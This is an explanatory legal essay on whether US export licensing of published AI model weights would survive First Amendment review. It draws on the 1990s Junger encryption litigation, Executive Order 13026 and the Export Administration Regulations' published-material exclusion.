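# Publishing AI Model Weights: Protected Speech or Exported Technology?

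## Model weights, export licences and free-speech tests

May the United States government require a licence before someone posts AI model weights online? Model weights are the numbers an AI model acquires in training. Together with the model's architecture (the fixed plan of its calculations), they determine what it outputs. Some companies publish them so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. If this is publication like any other, the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, is an obstacle to requiring a licence. But posting weights may be closer to shipping a machine abroad, and the government has licensed exports of that kind for decades.

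The nearest precedent is encryption. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to post encryption software online. Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor, sued and obtained an appeals court ruling that source code is protected speech. But Executive Order 13026, issued in 1996, made encryption software easier to control by declaring that it was not "technology" for export purposes. Both the ruling and the order concerned programs that people write. Since no one writes model weights by hand, it is far from obvious how much of the 1990s reasoning applies to them.

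As of December 2026, no court is known to have decided whether model weights are speech, and Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) calls the question unclear. No general export rule requires a licence to publish weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department removed its listing for weights in November 2026.

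### What a weights file contains

A language model breaks text into small units called tokens and calculates which token is likely to come next. The calculation is mostly multiplication and addition, and the weights are the numbers the model multiplies by. A toy model with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, might compute w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ and w₂ are its weights. Real models chain together enormous numbers of such sums. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, deals with models with at least tens of billions of weights. At two bytes each, ten billion weights fill about 20 gigabytes.

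Training sets the values. It typically starts from numbers that are close to random. A program gives the model a passage, lets it predict the next token, and scores the error as a single number, the loss L. For every weight w, the program then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the loss, and moves the weight a little in that direction:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and η is a small step size. The program repeats this update over a body of text that can contain trillions of tokens, according to NTIA. Developers choose the text, the architecture, the objective and the step size, but the training procedure determines the weights.

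In ordinary software, source code is a program written in a language that people can read and write. A programmer who sees the line `total = price + tax` knows what it does and can explain any mistake in it to a colleague. Object code is the same program translated into binary instructions that a processor executes. A program called a compiler does the translation automatically, which is why the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio called the two forms "essentially interchangeable" in *Junger v. Daley* (1998).

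A weights file does not fit neatly into either category, source code or object code. Like object code, it appears to a reader as page after page of numbers, but no compiler produced it from source text, and a processor cannot execute it alone. A separate program, written in ordinary source code, has to load the numbers and carry out the multiplications. Weights by themselves are therefore more like data than like a program. Combined with the architecture, they are the entire working model, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 essay in the Harvard Law Review. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein made a sharper distinction in Lawfare in 2024, writing that humans use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights "function solely as machine-readable instructions". Much of the legal dispute is about whether he is right.

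Publishing a model's weights is called an open-weight release. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) explains the term with a recent example, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August describes such models as ones anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". A developer can instead keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, so that customers send in questions and get answers without receiving the weights.

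Releasing a model's weights changes who controls the model. Users can retrain it on new data, and NTIA points out that they can also train away its safeguards and share the result. They can run it on their own computers, which keeps their data private and prevents the developer from seeing what they do. The developer cannot recall the weights, because people who have downloaded them can go on sharing them even if a hosting site deletes its copy. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. A government worried about a particular model therefore needs to act before its release, which it can do by requiring a licence.

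### How an export licence works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of civilian items and of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules cover everything in the United States and everything of US origin anywhere in the world, apart from a set of exclusions. An item can be "subject to the EAR" without needing a licence. Whether it needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

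An exporter first checks the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. The Commerce Department's guide *Commerce Control List (CCL)* explains that the list has ten broad categories, each with five product groups. The letter in the number gives the group, such as D for software and E for "technology". Encryption hardware is 5A002, encryption software is 5D002 and encryption "technology" is 5E002. The Bureau of Industry and Security's format for each entry includes a description of the items, the licence requirements and any exceptions. Items that are subject to the rules but not on the list are classified as EAR99.

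In export control law, "technology" means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so the term would cover a blueprint for a missile engine but not the engine itself.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave model weights their own ECCN, 4E091, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The E put weights in the "technology" group. The rule's abstract limits the control to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", meaning models whose developers had not published the weights, so even this rule was not aimed at open-weight releases. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, never enforced it, and formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which is mainly about chips.

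BIS can also act without a general rule, by using an is-informed letter to notify one company that a particular export now needs a licence. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that on June 12, 2026 the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two named models to any foreign person. However, Anthropic was offering those models as a hosted service and had not published their weights.

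Posting a file online could count as exporting it because the general definition of an export covers any "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", by whatever means. When a server in Ohio answers a download request from Berlin, it sends a copy to Germany, even if the person who posted the file never thought about Germany. Under the regulations, making encryption software available on a website that people abroad can reach is an export unless the poster takes adequate precautions against unauthorised transfer. In 1998 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio found the precautions so hard for ordinary users to carry out that almost any online posting of software was an export. Because the website provision covers only encryption software, the argument that posting weights is an export would have to rest on the general definition.

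Releasing controlled "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a deemed export. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in Boston shows controlled source code to a Brazilian colleague, the engineer has exported it to Brazil. The rule exempts object code, presumably because a person can learn something from reading source code but very little from reading binary. Because of this exemption, the classification of weights has practical consequences.

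The most important provision for anyone who wants to publish is the published exclusion, under which "technology" and software made available to the public generally fall outside the EAR. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), covers unclassified material made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" through routes such as libraries, open conferences and public internet sites.

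Posting a file may be an export, but it also publishes the file, and the export rules do not cover published files. Under the text as it stood in August 2026, someone who puts weights on an open download page therefore probably needs no licence. Some releases may be an exception, because NTIA notes that certain AI licences restrict redistribution, and a file that people are not allowed to pass on freely is arguably not "published" in the required sense.

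The exclusion is also only a regulation, and BIS has already made two exceptions to it. Published encryption software stays under the EAR unless it meets extra conditions. Files for making a firearm, or its frame or receiver, also stay under the EAR if they are online in a form ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. Both exceptions cover files that a machine can act on, and BIS could easily draft a third for weights on the same pattern. Its legality would depend partly on the export statutes and partly on the First Amendment.

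### The free-speech tests

The 1998 *Junger* opinion is a convenient guide to the constitutional tests because the judge had to work through most of them. An appeals court reversed the result in 2000, but the reversal did not change the tests, which come from the Supreme Court.

First Amendment law distinguishes speech from conduct. Telling a neighbour that the speed limit on your street is too low is speech, while driving at twice the limit is conduct that the police may stop without worrying about the First Amendment. The line is not always clear. The Supreme Court has remarked that one can find "some kernel of expression in almost every activity", including a walk down the street, but that a kernel is not enough for protection. Some words are also unprotected, such as face-to-face insults likely to start a fight. In a case about files for 3D-printed guns, a federal appeals court held in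 February 2026 that code can be protected speech but that the publisher had not shown its own code to be expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026).

Some conduct is protected as speech, under a test from *Spence v. Washington* (1974). The person must intend to convey a particular message, and those who see the act must be very likely to understand it. A pupil who wears a black armband to school during the Vietnam War passes easily, but someone who ties the same cloth round a sleeve to keep it out of the paint does not. Poems and newspaper articles are already speech and don't have to pass *Spence*, so a publisher of weights would much rather have a court treat the file as text than as conduct.

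Once expression is involved, the court looks at what the rule targets. A town that bans loudspeakers in residential streets after ten at night has a content-neutral rule, because it applies equally to campaign speeches and ice-cream vans. A ban on campaign speeches over loudspeakers is content-based, because a police officer has to listen to the words to know whether anyone is breaking it. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), a case about cable television, the Supreme Court held that singling out one medium does not by itself make a rule content-based. This holding helps a government that wants to regulate weights files as a class.

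Content-neutral rules face intermediate scrutiny. The most important version for code comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for burning his draft card in protest. The rule must further an important government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the restriction must be no greater than is essential. For example, a ban on open fires in city parks during a dry summer would prevent a protester from making her point vividly by burning an effigy there, but it would apply equally to cooking fires, and she could still carry the effigy on a pole. "Essential" is less strict in practice than it sounds, because under *Turner* the government need not choose the least restrictive rule, as long as its rule does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

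Strict scrutiny applies to content-based rules and is much harder to survive. The government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Suppose a city allows lawn signs on every subject except the coming vote on the school budget. The city cannot justify that exception by its interest in tidy streets, because signs about the budget are no uglier than other signs.

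A prior restraint is a rule that forbids expression unless an official permits it in advance. Suppose a town makes people show their leaflets to the police chief before handing them out. The chief can hold up a lawful leaflet out of dislike or just by being slow. If the town instead let people hand out what they like and left anyone they libel to sue, only unlawful leaflets would be penalised. Courts therefore start from a heavy presumption against prior restraints, for which the *Junger* judge cited the Supreme Court's 1971 decision on the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that the government had tried to keep out of the newspapers. An export licence works like the leaflet rule, because the publisher needs permission before posting the file. The government's best reason for requiring permission first is that no penalty can bring back a file that thousands of people have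 downloaded. But the presumption protects only expression, so much of the argument is about whether a weights file is expression at all.

The last term, "facial challenge", means a claim that a rule is invalid as written. If the chief turns down a leaflet about potholes, its author can argue that this refusal was unlawful, or she can bring a facial challenge and argue that nobody should have to ask the chief. A successful facial challenge would free every leafleteer in town from the rule, but it is harder to win because the court will generally look at everything the rule covers, not only her leaflet. A developer refused a licence for one model would face the same choice, and a rule on weights might cover anything from a chatbot to a model that designs proteins.

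## The Junger litigation, 1996 to 2000

Peter Junger taught a course called "Computers and the Law" at Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland. In his *Declaration of Peter D. Junger*, he said he had taught it in 1986 and every year from 1992 to 1995. In May 1993 he wrote a short encryption program for the next class. It was probably a one-time pad, a cipher simple enough to work by hand.

A computer stores the letter "I" as eight binary digits, 01001001. To send it secretly, the two parties first agree on a random key of the same length, say 11010110. The program compares the two strings digit by digit, writing a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they match, which gives 10011111. The recipient runs the program on that result with the same key to recover the original 01001001. The method fits into one line of the programming language C.

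The State Department, which then ran the controls, classed encryption software as a munition. Under its arms regulations, disclosing such software to a foreign person was an export even inside the United States. Exporters had to register, pay a fee of at least $250, and then obtain a licence. According to Junger's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (1996), he began asking the State Department, the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) in May 1993 whether the rules covered his program, but got no answer he could rely on. He then made his students certify that they were US citizens or permanent residents, except for some Canadians in 1994 who he believed were exempt.

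In August 1994, according to the complaint, Paul Leyland of Oxford University used an online discussion group to post a one-line program that did the same job as Junger's. Junger wanted to post his own in reply but was afraid to. When he emailed Leyland for permission to use the one-line program in class, he believed the rules barred him from including it in the message, even though Leyland had written it.

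Junger sued in August 1996. His main claim was that the licensing system was a prior restraint. He also claimed that the rules were vague and too broad, that they violated academic freedom and freedom of association, and that officials had gone beyond the powers Congress gave them. On practical grounds, he objected that a licence applicant had to identify every recipient, which nobody can do for the visitors to a website.

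The government replied that Junger could not challenge the rules because he had never applied for permission, according to his lawyers' press release *Government Argues That Law Professor Cannot Challenge Regulation* (1996). On November 15, five days before the court was due to hear argument, President Clinton signed Executive Order 13026, which moved regulation of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Junger had to redirect his suit at the Commerce Department, and the case became *Junger v. Daley*, after Commerce Secretary William Daley.

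### The classification requests of 1997

Before amending the complaint, Junger's lawyers tried to find out what the new rules covered. On June 12, 1997, they sent the Commerce Department three applications asking it to classify several encryption programs and some other material. The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, answered on July 4. It put four of the five programs Junger had submitted under 5D002, the control number for encryption software, so he needed a licence to post them.

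The bureau added to this answer in August, and *Developments in the Junger suit* (Junger, 1997) described the replies as a mixed bag of surprises. The programs the bureau controlled included Junger's own C program, which had several encryption methods, and Adam Back's three-line Perl version of RSA, a well-known cipher. But the bureau released from control Leyland's one-line program and two versions of Junger's one-time pad, one of them in machine code. It did not explain why it had freed what Junger called the one unbreakable form of encryption. It may have done so because a one-time pad needs a secret key as long as the message, which makes it a poor tool for strangers who want to communicate online.

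Junger had also submitted several pages of links to strong encryption programs on servers outside the United States. The bureau told him that publishing the links was not an export. He could therefore tell people in any country where to download a program, though he needed a licence to offer it himself.

The bureau found that Junger could export the printed first chapter of his textbook without a licence, but that a chapter in electronic form would need one if it contained 5D002 software. His chapter contained only simple one-time pads, and in August the bureau confirmed that he could export all of it in any form, according to a footnote in the ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio. The bureau therefore never barred the electronic chapter, but it did take the position that code exportable without a licence on paper could require one on a disk.

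Junger never applied for a licence for the four controlled programs. Without a refusal to complain about, he had to bring a facial challenge.

### Judge Gwin's ruling for the government

Both sides asked for summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial when the material facts are not in dispute. On July 2, 1998, Judge James Gwin of the Northern District of Ohio decided for the government on every point.

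Gwin first considered whether source code is expressive enough for the First Amendment to protect it. In Daniel Bernstein's similar case, a California judge had ruled that it was, because recipes and instruction manuals are also purely functional and are still speech. Gwin rejected the comparison because a recipe gives a cook instructions, while source code "actually performs the function it describes". He thought this made encryption software "indistinguishable from dedicated computer hardware". He accepted that trained programmers can read source code and that people like Junger use it to exchange ideas. But he believed that, in the great majority of cases, people export encryption code to transfer its function.

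The claim about performing a function is wrong if taken literally, because source code does nothing until other software translates it, as Gwin said earlier in the opinion. His better argument was that translation takes "a single keystroke". Someone who downloads an encryption program can use it without understanding the code, whereas a cook has to understand a recipe to make the meal. That argument would apply at least as well to model weights, since hardly anyone who runs a model reads the weights first.

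Gwin then asked whether exporting source code could count as expressive conduct under the *Spence* test, which requires an intended and understandable message. He compared it with two protests that the Supreme Court had protected, a pupil's black armband and a burning flag. The armband carried "an unmistakable message" about the Vietnam War, and the politics of the flag burning were "overwhelmingly apparent". Gwin found that exporting source code had neither quality and so failed the test. This was a demanding way to apply *Spence*, because the Supreme Court had used those phrases to describe two easy cases and Gwin treated them as the standard that code had to meet. He also considered exports of source code in general, although Junger was a teacher who wanted to show students how a program works.

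The prior restraint claim failed largely for the same reason. Under *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), a person can challenge a licensing law on its face only if the law is aimed at expression or at "conduct commonly associated with expression". Gwin held that exporting encryption software is not such conduct. He compared it to sitting on the pavement. A federal appeals court had upheld a Seattle ban on sitting on certain pavements because sitting is not usually a way of expressing something, even though street musicians and political groups sometimes sat there to make a point. Because Gwin found no prior restraint, he did not have to consider Junger's complaint that the rules lacked safeguards against abuse by licensing officials.

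The judge quickly rejected the vagueness and overbreadth claims. He did not find the regulations vague, because they were detailed enough to specify key lengths in bits. An overbreadth claim lets someone attack a law because of its effect on other people, but Junger's fellow academics suffered exactly the same injury as Junger.

Gwin then had to decide which level of scrutiny applied. Junger argued that the rule was content-based because it treated encryption software more harshly than other software. Gwin disagreed, reasoning that the rule applied to software because of what it could do, regardless of any views expressed in it. He cited the president's statement in the 1996 order that the controls were based on functional capacity, and noted that the rules did not restrict books or public information about cryptography.

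Junger also objected to treating electronic copies differently from printed ones. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court had refused to give speech on the internet less protection than speech elsewhere. Gwin distinguished that case because it concerned indecent material. He reasoned that a lewd photograph does the same thing on a screen as in a magazine, whereas encryption code only describes a procedure on paper but can carry it out in a computer.

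Gwin considered the rule content-neutral, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. He found that the government had an important interest, because encryption in the hands of foreign targets could have "a debilitating effect" on the NSA's ability to gather intelligence. Some encryption software was already available abroad, but he reasoned that the government could still want to limit further distribution. He also thought Junger had exaggerated how available it was.

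He also found the rule tailored closely enough. It was more lenient toward weak encryption software, such as programs with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys. According to government testimony, a computer could try every 40-bit key in 3.6 to 5.5 hours but would need 27 to 41 years to try every 56-bit key. People could also still discuss cryptography in print.

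The argument about print would be much weaker for model weights. At 500 numbers to a page, ten billion weights would fill 20 million pages. A developer could still publish papers about how the model works, but could not practically print the model itself.

Gwin treated Junger's academic freedom and association claims as waived because neither side had briefed them, and he said he had no jurisdiction over a statutory argument about informational materials.

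Junger responded to the ruling on a mailing list. *Peter Junger, Digital Freedom Fighter* (Cohn and Tien, 2007), a tribute by two of the lawyers who had represented Bernstein, reprints part of his response. "Numbers are not devices," he argued. They can encode a melody, a stock price or the instructions for a bread-baking machine, but they cannot be the machine. He gave the example of the string 01001001, which stands for the number 73 and, in a text file, for the letter "I". Nobody who types a letter thinks of it as operating a circuit, and Junger considered a stored program to be text in the same way.

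This is a good answer to the claim that code is literally a piece of hardware. But it doesn't show that any given file expresses something, because every digital file is a string of numbers, whether it contains a novel or a virus. A publisher of weights could use it to argue that being a list of numbers doesn't disqualify a file from protection, but would need another argument to show that weights deserve protection.

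### The rule changes before the appeal is decided

Junger appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, whose decisions bind the federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. In March 1999, the American Association of University Professors and a free-expression centre filed a brief arguing that the case for protecting source code is clearest when scholars use it to communicate.

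The government changed the regulations after the judges had heard oral argument but before they ruled. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect on January 14 and carried out a policy that the White House had announced the previous September. This was a large change for someone in Junger's position, who could now post publicly available encryption source code without a licence or a review, as long as the bureau received the web address or a copy of the code by the time of posting. This could be done by email, which the bureau estimated would take five minutes to write.

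One condition was that the code could not be subject to an agreement to pay royalties on products made with it, although a separate provision treated royalty-bearing public code in much the same way. Another was that nobody could knowingly export the code to any of seven countries, including Cuba, Iran and North Korea. But the bureau stated that posting code where anyone could download it did not count as knowledge of a forbidden export, which removed most of the risk for people who put code on a website.

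The new provision did not cover object code, so someone who wanted to post a compiled encryption program usually had to submit it for review first. The bureau said it had made the change for source code partly to take account of open-source development, in which programmers publish their code so that others can read and improve it.

Encryption software also remained subject to the EAR even after publication. The bureau had created an exception to the licence requirement without giving up its authority over published code, so it could narrow the exception later with another rule. Still, the constitutional objection was now much weaker, because officials merely received an email and could no longer stop a publication by refusing a licence.

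Phil Karn, who had brought another encryption case, wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* that public source code had become "effectively freely exportable". He let the court dismiss his suit, but Junger continued with his own.

### The Sixth Circuit reverses

On April 4, 2000, a three-judge panel unanimously reversed Gwin's decision in a five-page opinion by Chief Judge Boyce Martin. The Sixth Circuit called the question difficult because source code both expresses ideas and performs functions. The government had made the question somewhat easier by conceding that programmers and scholars can use encryption source code to convey information about cryptography. Ordinary prose can also explain an encryption program, as it can a formula, but Martin considered code the most efficient and precise way to explain such a program to people who know the programming language.

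Martin agreed with Gwin that source code is functional but disagreed about how that affects its protection. Gwin had found that the code's function outweighed its expression, so it was not protected, which left little else to decide. Martin held that a medium can have a function and still be protected, and that the function matters later, when a court asks whether the government has a good enough reason to regulate. He cited *O'Brien*, the draft-card case, in which the Supreme Court had applied First Amendment scrutiny to an act with both functional and expressive features.

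Whether code is protected determines what the government has to prove. If code is unprotected, the government hardly has to justify a licence requirement. If code is protected, the government has to show that the harms it fears are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule will reduce them directly and materially. Martin took this standard from *Turner*.

Martin used examples from the arts to show that speech need not be understood by everyone. The Supreme Court had described Jackson Pollock's paintings, Arnold Schoenberg's music and Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" as plainly protected. Martin added that most people cannot read a musical score, but musicians use scores to communicate with each other, and programmers use source code in the same way.

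In a one-sentence holding, Martin wrote that the First Amendment protects source code because people can use it expressively, to share information and ideas about programming. He did not limit the holding to encryption, teaching or code that its author intends other people to read.

The comparison between source code and a musical score works because people can learn to read both. A trained musician can read a page of Schoenberg and imagine roughly how it sounds, and a programmer can, with some effort, recognize RSA in Back's three lines of Perl. The comparison helps a publisher of weights only if some people can read weights in a similar way.

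### What the court did not decide, and how the case ended

The Sixth Circuit did not strike down the licence rule. It said that national security interests can outweigh protected speech and that the record did not settle whether they did in this case. Cohn and Tien were mistaken about *Junger* when they wrote that the encryption cases had ended with the regulations "declared unconstitutional".

The court also left open whether Junger could bring a facial challenge. It sent that question back to Gwin to consider in light of the January amendments, and said he had to answer it before applying any level of scrutiny. Martin discussed intermediate scrutiny, which suggests that he expected it to apply, but he did not hold that the rule was content-neutral or say whether it was a prior restraint.

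The holding also does not cover object code, which the opinion defines at the start but does not discuss in its legal analysis. Martin's reasons were about people who read and write source code to exchange ideas. Very few people read binary, so those reasons do not readily apply to object code, even though one could argue that it should have the same protection because it is the same program in another form. *Junger* is therefore a precedent for protecting source code, and a court deciding about any other kind of file would need further reasons.

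The parties settled before Gwin ruled on the case a second time. In a 2003 message reproduced in LinuxSecurity's *Impact of Bernstein Cryptography Case Dismissal on Software Rights*, Junger wrote that he still thought the amended rules "constitutionally questionable", but that he and his lawyers settled "rather than risking our victory in the 6th Circuit". The message does not include the settlement terms.

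Settling made sense for Junger because the rules now required an email instead of a licence, which left him little to gain for himself, and another appeal could have produced a worse precedent. Because the case settled, no court ever applied the Sixth Circuit's approach to the encryption rules. The government has never had to show, under *Junger*, that its fears about published encryption code were real or that licensing reduced the danger.

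The Junger precedent became more prominent in 2003, when a court dismissed Bernstein's case without deciding whether the rules then in force were constitutional. In *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a law professor who had written about encryption controls conceded that Junger had been right, after initially doubting that he should sue at all. To the professor, the complaint had seemed like "a put-up job", since one could surely teach a law course without source code, and a mathematician who wanted to publish his own work had looked like a stronger plaintiff.

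### Fromer's criticism of the holding

In *Constitutional Law*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, Jeanne Fromer (2001) argued that Junger deserved protection but that the Sixth Circuit had been "too sweeping" in giving it to all source code. In her view, the court should have used the *Spence* test and looked at the particular code, why someone distributes it and who receives it.

Fromer accepted the comparison between code and a recipe, but she pointed out that source code can go either to a person who wants to learn how to do something or to a machine that will do it. Her example of code that goes to a machine was encryption code that a company supplies with an internet browser. The browser runs the code without the user seeing it, so the company is not trying to tell the user anything, and the code fails the first part of *Spence*.

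Junger's code passed the first part of the test because he meant to teach his students with it. The second part, whether viewers would probably understand the message, was harder because strangers could also download the code. Fromer argued that most of them could read it, since anyone who only wanted to encrypt files could find a ready-made program that did not need compiling. She acknowledged that the Supreme Court has never said whether the relevant viewers are the general public or the usual audience. But she inferred from its remark about Pollock that it meant the usual audience, because the general public does not understand abstract art either.

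Gwin and Fromer applied the same test to the same program and reached opposite results. Gwin asked why people usually export encryption code, while Fromer asked why Junger was posting his. Her version seems fairer to an individual author, and it avoids the odd result of protecting a script that no human will ever look at on the same terms as a textbook example. But under her version, the same file could be speech when a professor posts it and not when a company does. Authors would have to guess in advance what a court will think of the audience, and those who face penalties for guessing wrong may well decide not to publish.

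An author could pass the test and still lose. Fromer cited the 1979 case of a magazine that wanted to print an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb. The court accepted that the First Amendment was at stake but temporarily blocked publication because it considered the national security interest compelling.

She also had "grave doubts" that a facial challenge to a law regulating source code could succeed. By then, most source code sent over the internet was code that browsers run automatically, so most applications of such a law would not affect speech. This objection is weaker when the rule covers only encryption code, since a court would consider only the code the rule covers. For a rule on model weights, the equivalent question would be how many people download weights to learn something from the file itself, and how many only want to run the model.

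## The 1996 order that encryption software is not "technology"

Fromer asked whether people use a piece of code to learn from it or to run it. President Clinton had already answered this for encryption software in Executive Order 13026, issued while Junger's case was still in the district court. He declared that the software needed export controls because of what it can do, and that it was therefore not "technology". This classification helped the Commerce Department require licences for programs that anyone could already read.

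### Why encryption moved to the Commerce Department

Before the order, the State Department controlled encryption through the US Munitions List. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, a 2001 history of the policy, the department generally did not allow exports with keys longer than 40 bits, except for banks and US-owned subsidiaries. American software companies objected because few wanted to make a separate, weaker version for foreign customers.

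Law enforcement and intelligence agencies worried that strong encryption would stop them from reading messages even when they had legal authority to do so. The administration preferred a solution called key recovery, in which a third party holds a spare decryption key that officials can obtain. No law limited the encryption that Americans could use within the United States. But a company that built key recovery into its export version would probably sell the same version to Americans, so export policy let the administration indirectly influence the domestic market.

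On November 15, 1996, the day of the order, the White House issued a memorandum moving non-military encryption to the Commerce Control List. Products designed for military uses stayed on the Munitions List. The transfer took effect on December 30, when the Commerce Department published an interim rule in the Federal Register (1996).

The interim rule required a licence for every destination except Canada. For two years, however, companies could export products with 56-bit keys and no key recovery if they committed to building or marketing products with key recovery. They had to renew this permission every six months by reporting their progress. The government was therefore using the controls partly to change what companies sold, which section 1(e) of the order expressly allowed.

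### What section 1(c) declared

In section 1(c) of *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, Clinton (1996) wrote that the government must control encryption software because of its "functional capacity, rather than because of any possible informational value". Officials were therefore not to treat it as "technology" under either the Export Administration Act of 1979 or the EAR.

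Paragraph 4 of the White House memorandum applied the same reasoning to source code, which "can easily and mechanically be transformed into object code". The new regulations were to treat encryption source code as "an encryption product, and not as technical data or technology".

The 1996 order treated encryption source code as a product rather than as "technology". With a telephone that scrambles calls, an engineer's description of the circuits is "technology", while the telephone itself is a product. Source code is hard to classify because a programmer can learn from it, as from the description, but a computer can also quickly and automatically convert it into a program that scrambles messages.

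Clinton's sentence explains why the government regulates encryption code, and the phrase "any possible informational value" leaves open whether the code contains information. A court may take such a statement as evidence of a rule's purpose, as Judge Gwin did. But a president's reasons for controlling code cannot settle whether it is speech, and the Sixth Circuit later protected source code without disputing that it has a function.

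Junger suspected that the administration had written the order to persuade the courts. On the day it was issued, Junger (1996), in *Executive order on crypto*, told a mailing list that an important part of it was "a rehash of arguments" that the government had made unsuccessfully against Bernstein and was also making against him. He thought the new policy made things "worse, not better". Junger was an opponent and had read the documents only quickly, but his suspicion was reasonable because the functional argument was the government's best answer to the claim that it was licensing speech.

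### More control without the label

The Export Administration Act's definition of "technology" covered information and know-how for making or using goods, and expressly included computer software. In Section 1(c), Clinton made an exception only for the encryption products that were, or would have been, on the Munitions List on November 15, 1996, and that then moved to the Commerce list.

Word processors and compilers kept their old status. Under the interim rule, software that the Commerce Department had controlled before December 30 also remained eligible for the usual treatment of publicly available material. The order therefore does not directly apply to model weights, and a president who wanted to treat them like encryption software would need a new order.

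Encryption software did not become freer when it stopped being "technology", because that label helped anyone who wanted to publish. The EAR excluded publicly available "technology" and software from control, and had further exclusions for fundamental research and for teaching in university courses. Physical goods had no comparable exclusions, presumably because they cannot be published.

Section 1(c) could not have removed these exclusions by itself. The EAR already distinguished software from "technology" and excluded both when published, so an encryption program that was not "technology" could still have been excluded as published software. The Commerce Department prevented this in the interim rule. A note to the control entry for encryption software, printed with the rule in the Federal Register (1996), required officials to treat such software "in the same manner as a commodity included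 in ECCN 5A002", the entry for encryption hardware. The note also made the licence exceptions for commodities (articles, materials or supplies) unavailable for the software.

Suppose that in 1997 a programmer in Chicago put two free programs on the same web page, a word processor and a strong encryption program. The word processor needed no licence because it was published software. Publication did not exempt the encryption program, because export rules treated it like a device. She needed a licence to post it unless she could keep it from reaching people abroad.

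The encryption program faced stricter controls than other software on the Commerce list, but not necessarily stricter than it had faced under the State Department. The rule's preamble in the Federal Register described the transfer as "no new curtailment of exports". The change even helped teachers. The State Department had treated showing encryption software to a foreign person inside the United States as an export. Under the new definition, exporting encryption software meant sending it abroad or transferring it to a foreign embassy or affiliate, and the definition did not mention foreign students in an American classroom.

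A separate provision required US persons to get a licence before giving technical assistance, including training, with the intent to help foreigners develop or manufacture controlled encryption abroad. The "mere teaching or discussion" of cryptography did not by itself establish this intent, even with foreigners present. Junger could therefore teach cryptography to a class that included foreign students, and under the new definition he could apparently also hand them his program. But he could not post it on his course website without a licence or adequate precautions.

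### Foreign availability, posting and judicial review

The 1979 Act had procedures for considering whether foreign customers could buy a controlled product elsewhere, which could lead the government to drop the control. In section 1(a), Clinton made these provisions inapplicable to the transferred encryption products. He determined that exports could harm national security even where comparable products were available abroad, and that nobody could examine the facts about availability in public or in court without revealing classified information. The Commerce Secretary could still consider foreign availability, but did not have to act on it.

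This removed what may have been the exporters' best argument. The Congressional Research Service cites a 1997 survey by Trusted Information Systems that found 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries. By June 1999, researchers at George Washington University had found more than 800 from 35 countries, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. Supporters of the controls conceded that some strong products were available but said few people used them. They hoped a later generation of products with key recovery would replace the existing ones.

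The supporters had a point, because a product that exists somewhere is less useful to a criminal than one that comes with every computer. A control can delay widespread use even if it cannot prevent determined people from getting the product. But the length of that delay is a factual question, and the order let the government answer it without showing exporters its evidence.

Foreign companies could normally re-export a product without US permission if American parts or code made up a small enough share of it. The White House memorandum that accompanied the order removed this allowance for the transferred encryption items, so a foreign manufacturer had to consider US rules before using even a small American encryption component.

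The memorandum's most important paragraph for people who wanted to publish made posting encryption code online an export, even if no one abroad downloaded it, unless the poster took adequate precautions.

The interim rule described those precautions. The website had to check that each computer requesting the file was in the United States. It had to tell the person downloading the software that it was subject to export controls and could not leave the country without a licence, and that person had to confirm that they understood. Anyone who wanted to use a different method needed the bureau's written approval.

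The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) offered the encryption program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) from a web page that tried to block foreign downloads. *Publish and be scanned*, a 1997 Irish Times article, reported that a copy of version 5 from MIT had nevertheless reached a server in the Netherlands soon after its release, presumably by illegal export. The precautions could protect a publisher from liability, but one person willing to break the rule could still send the software abroad.

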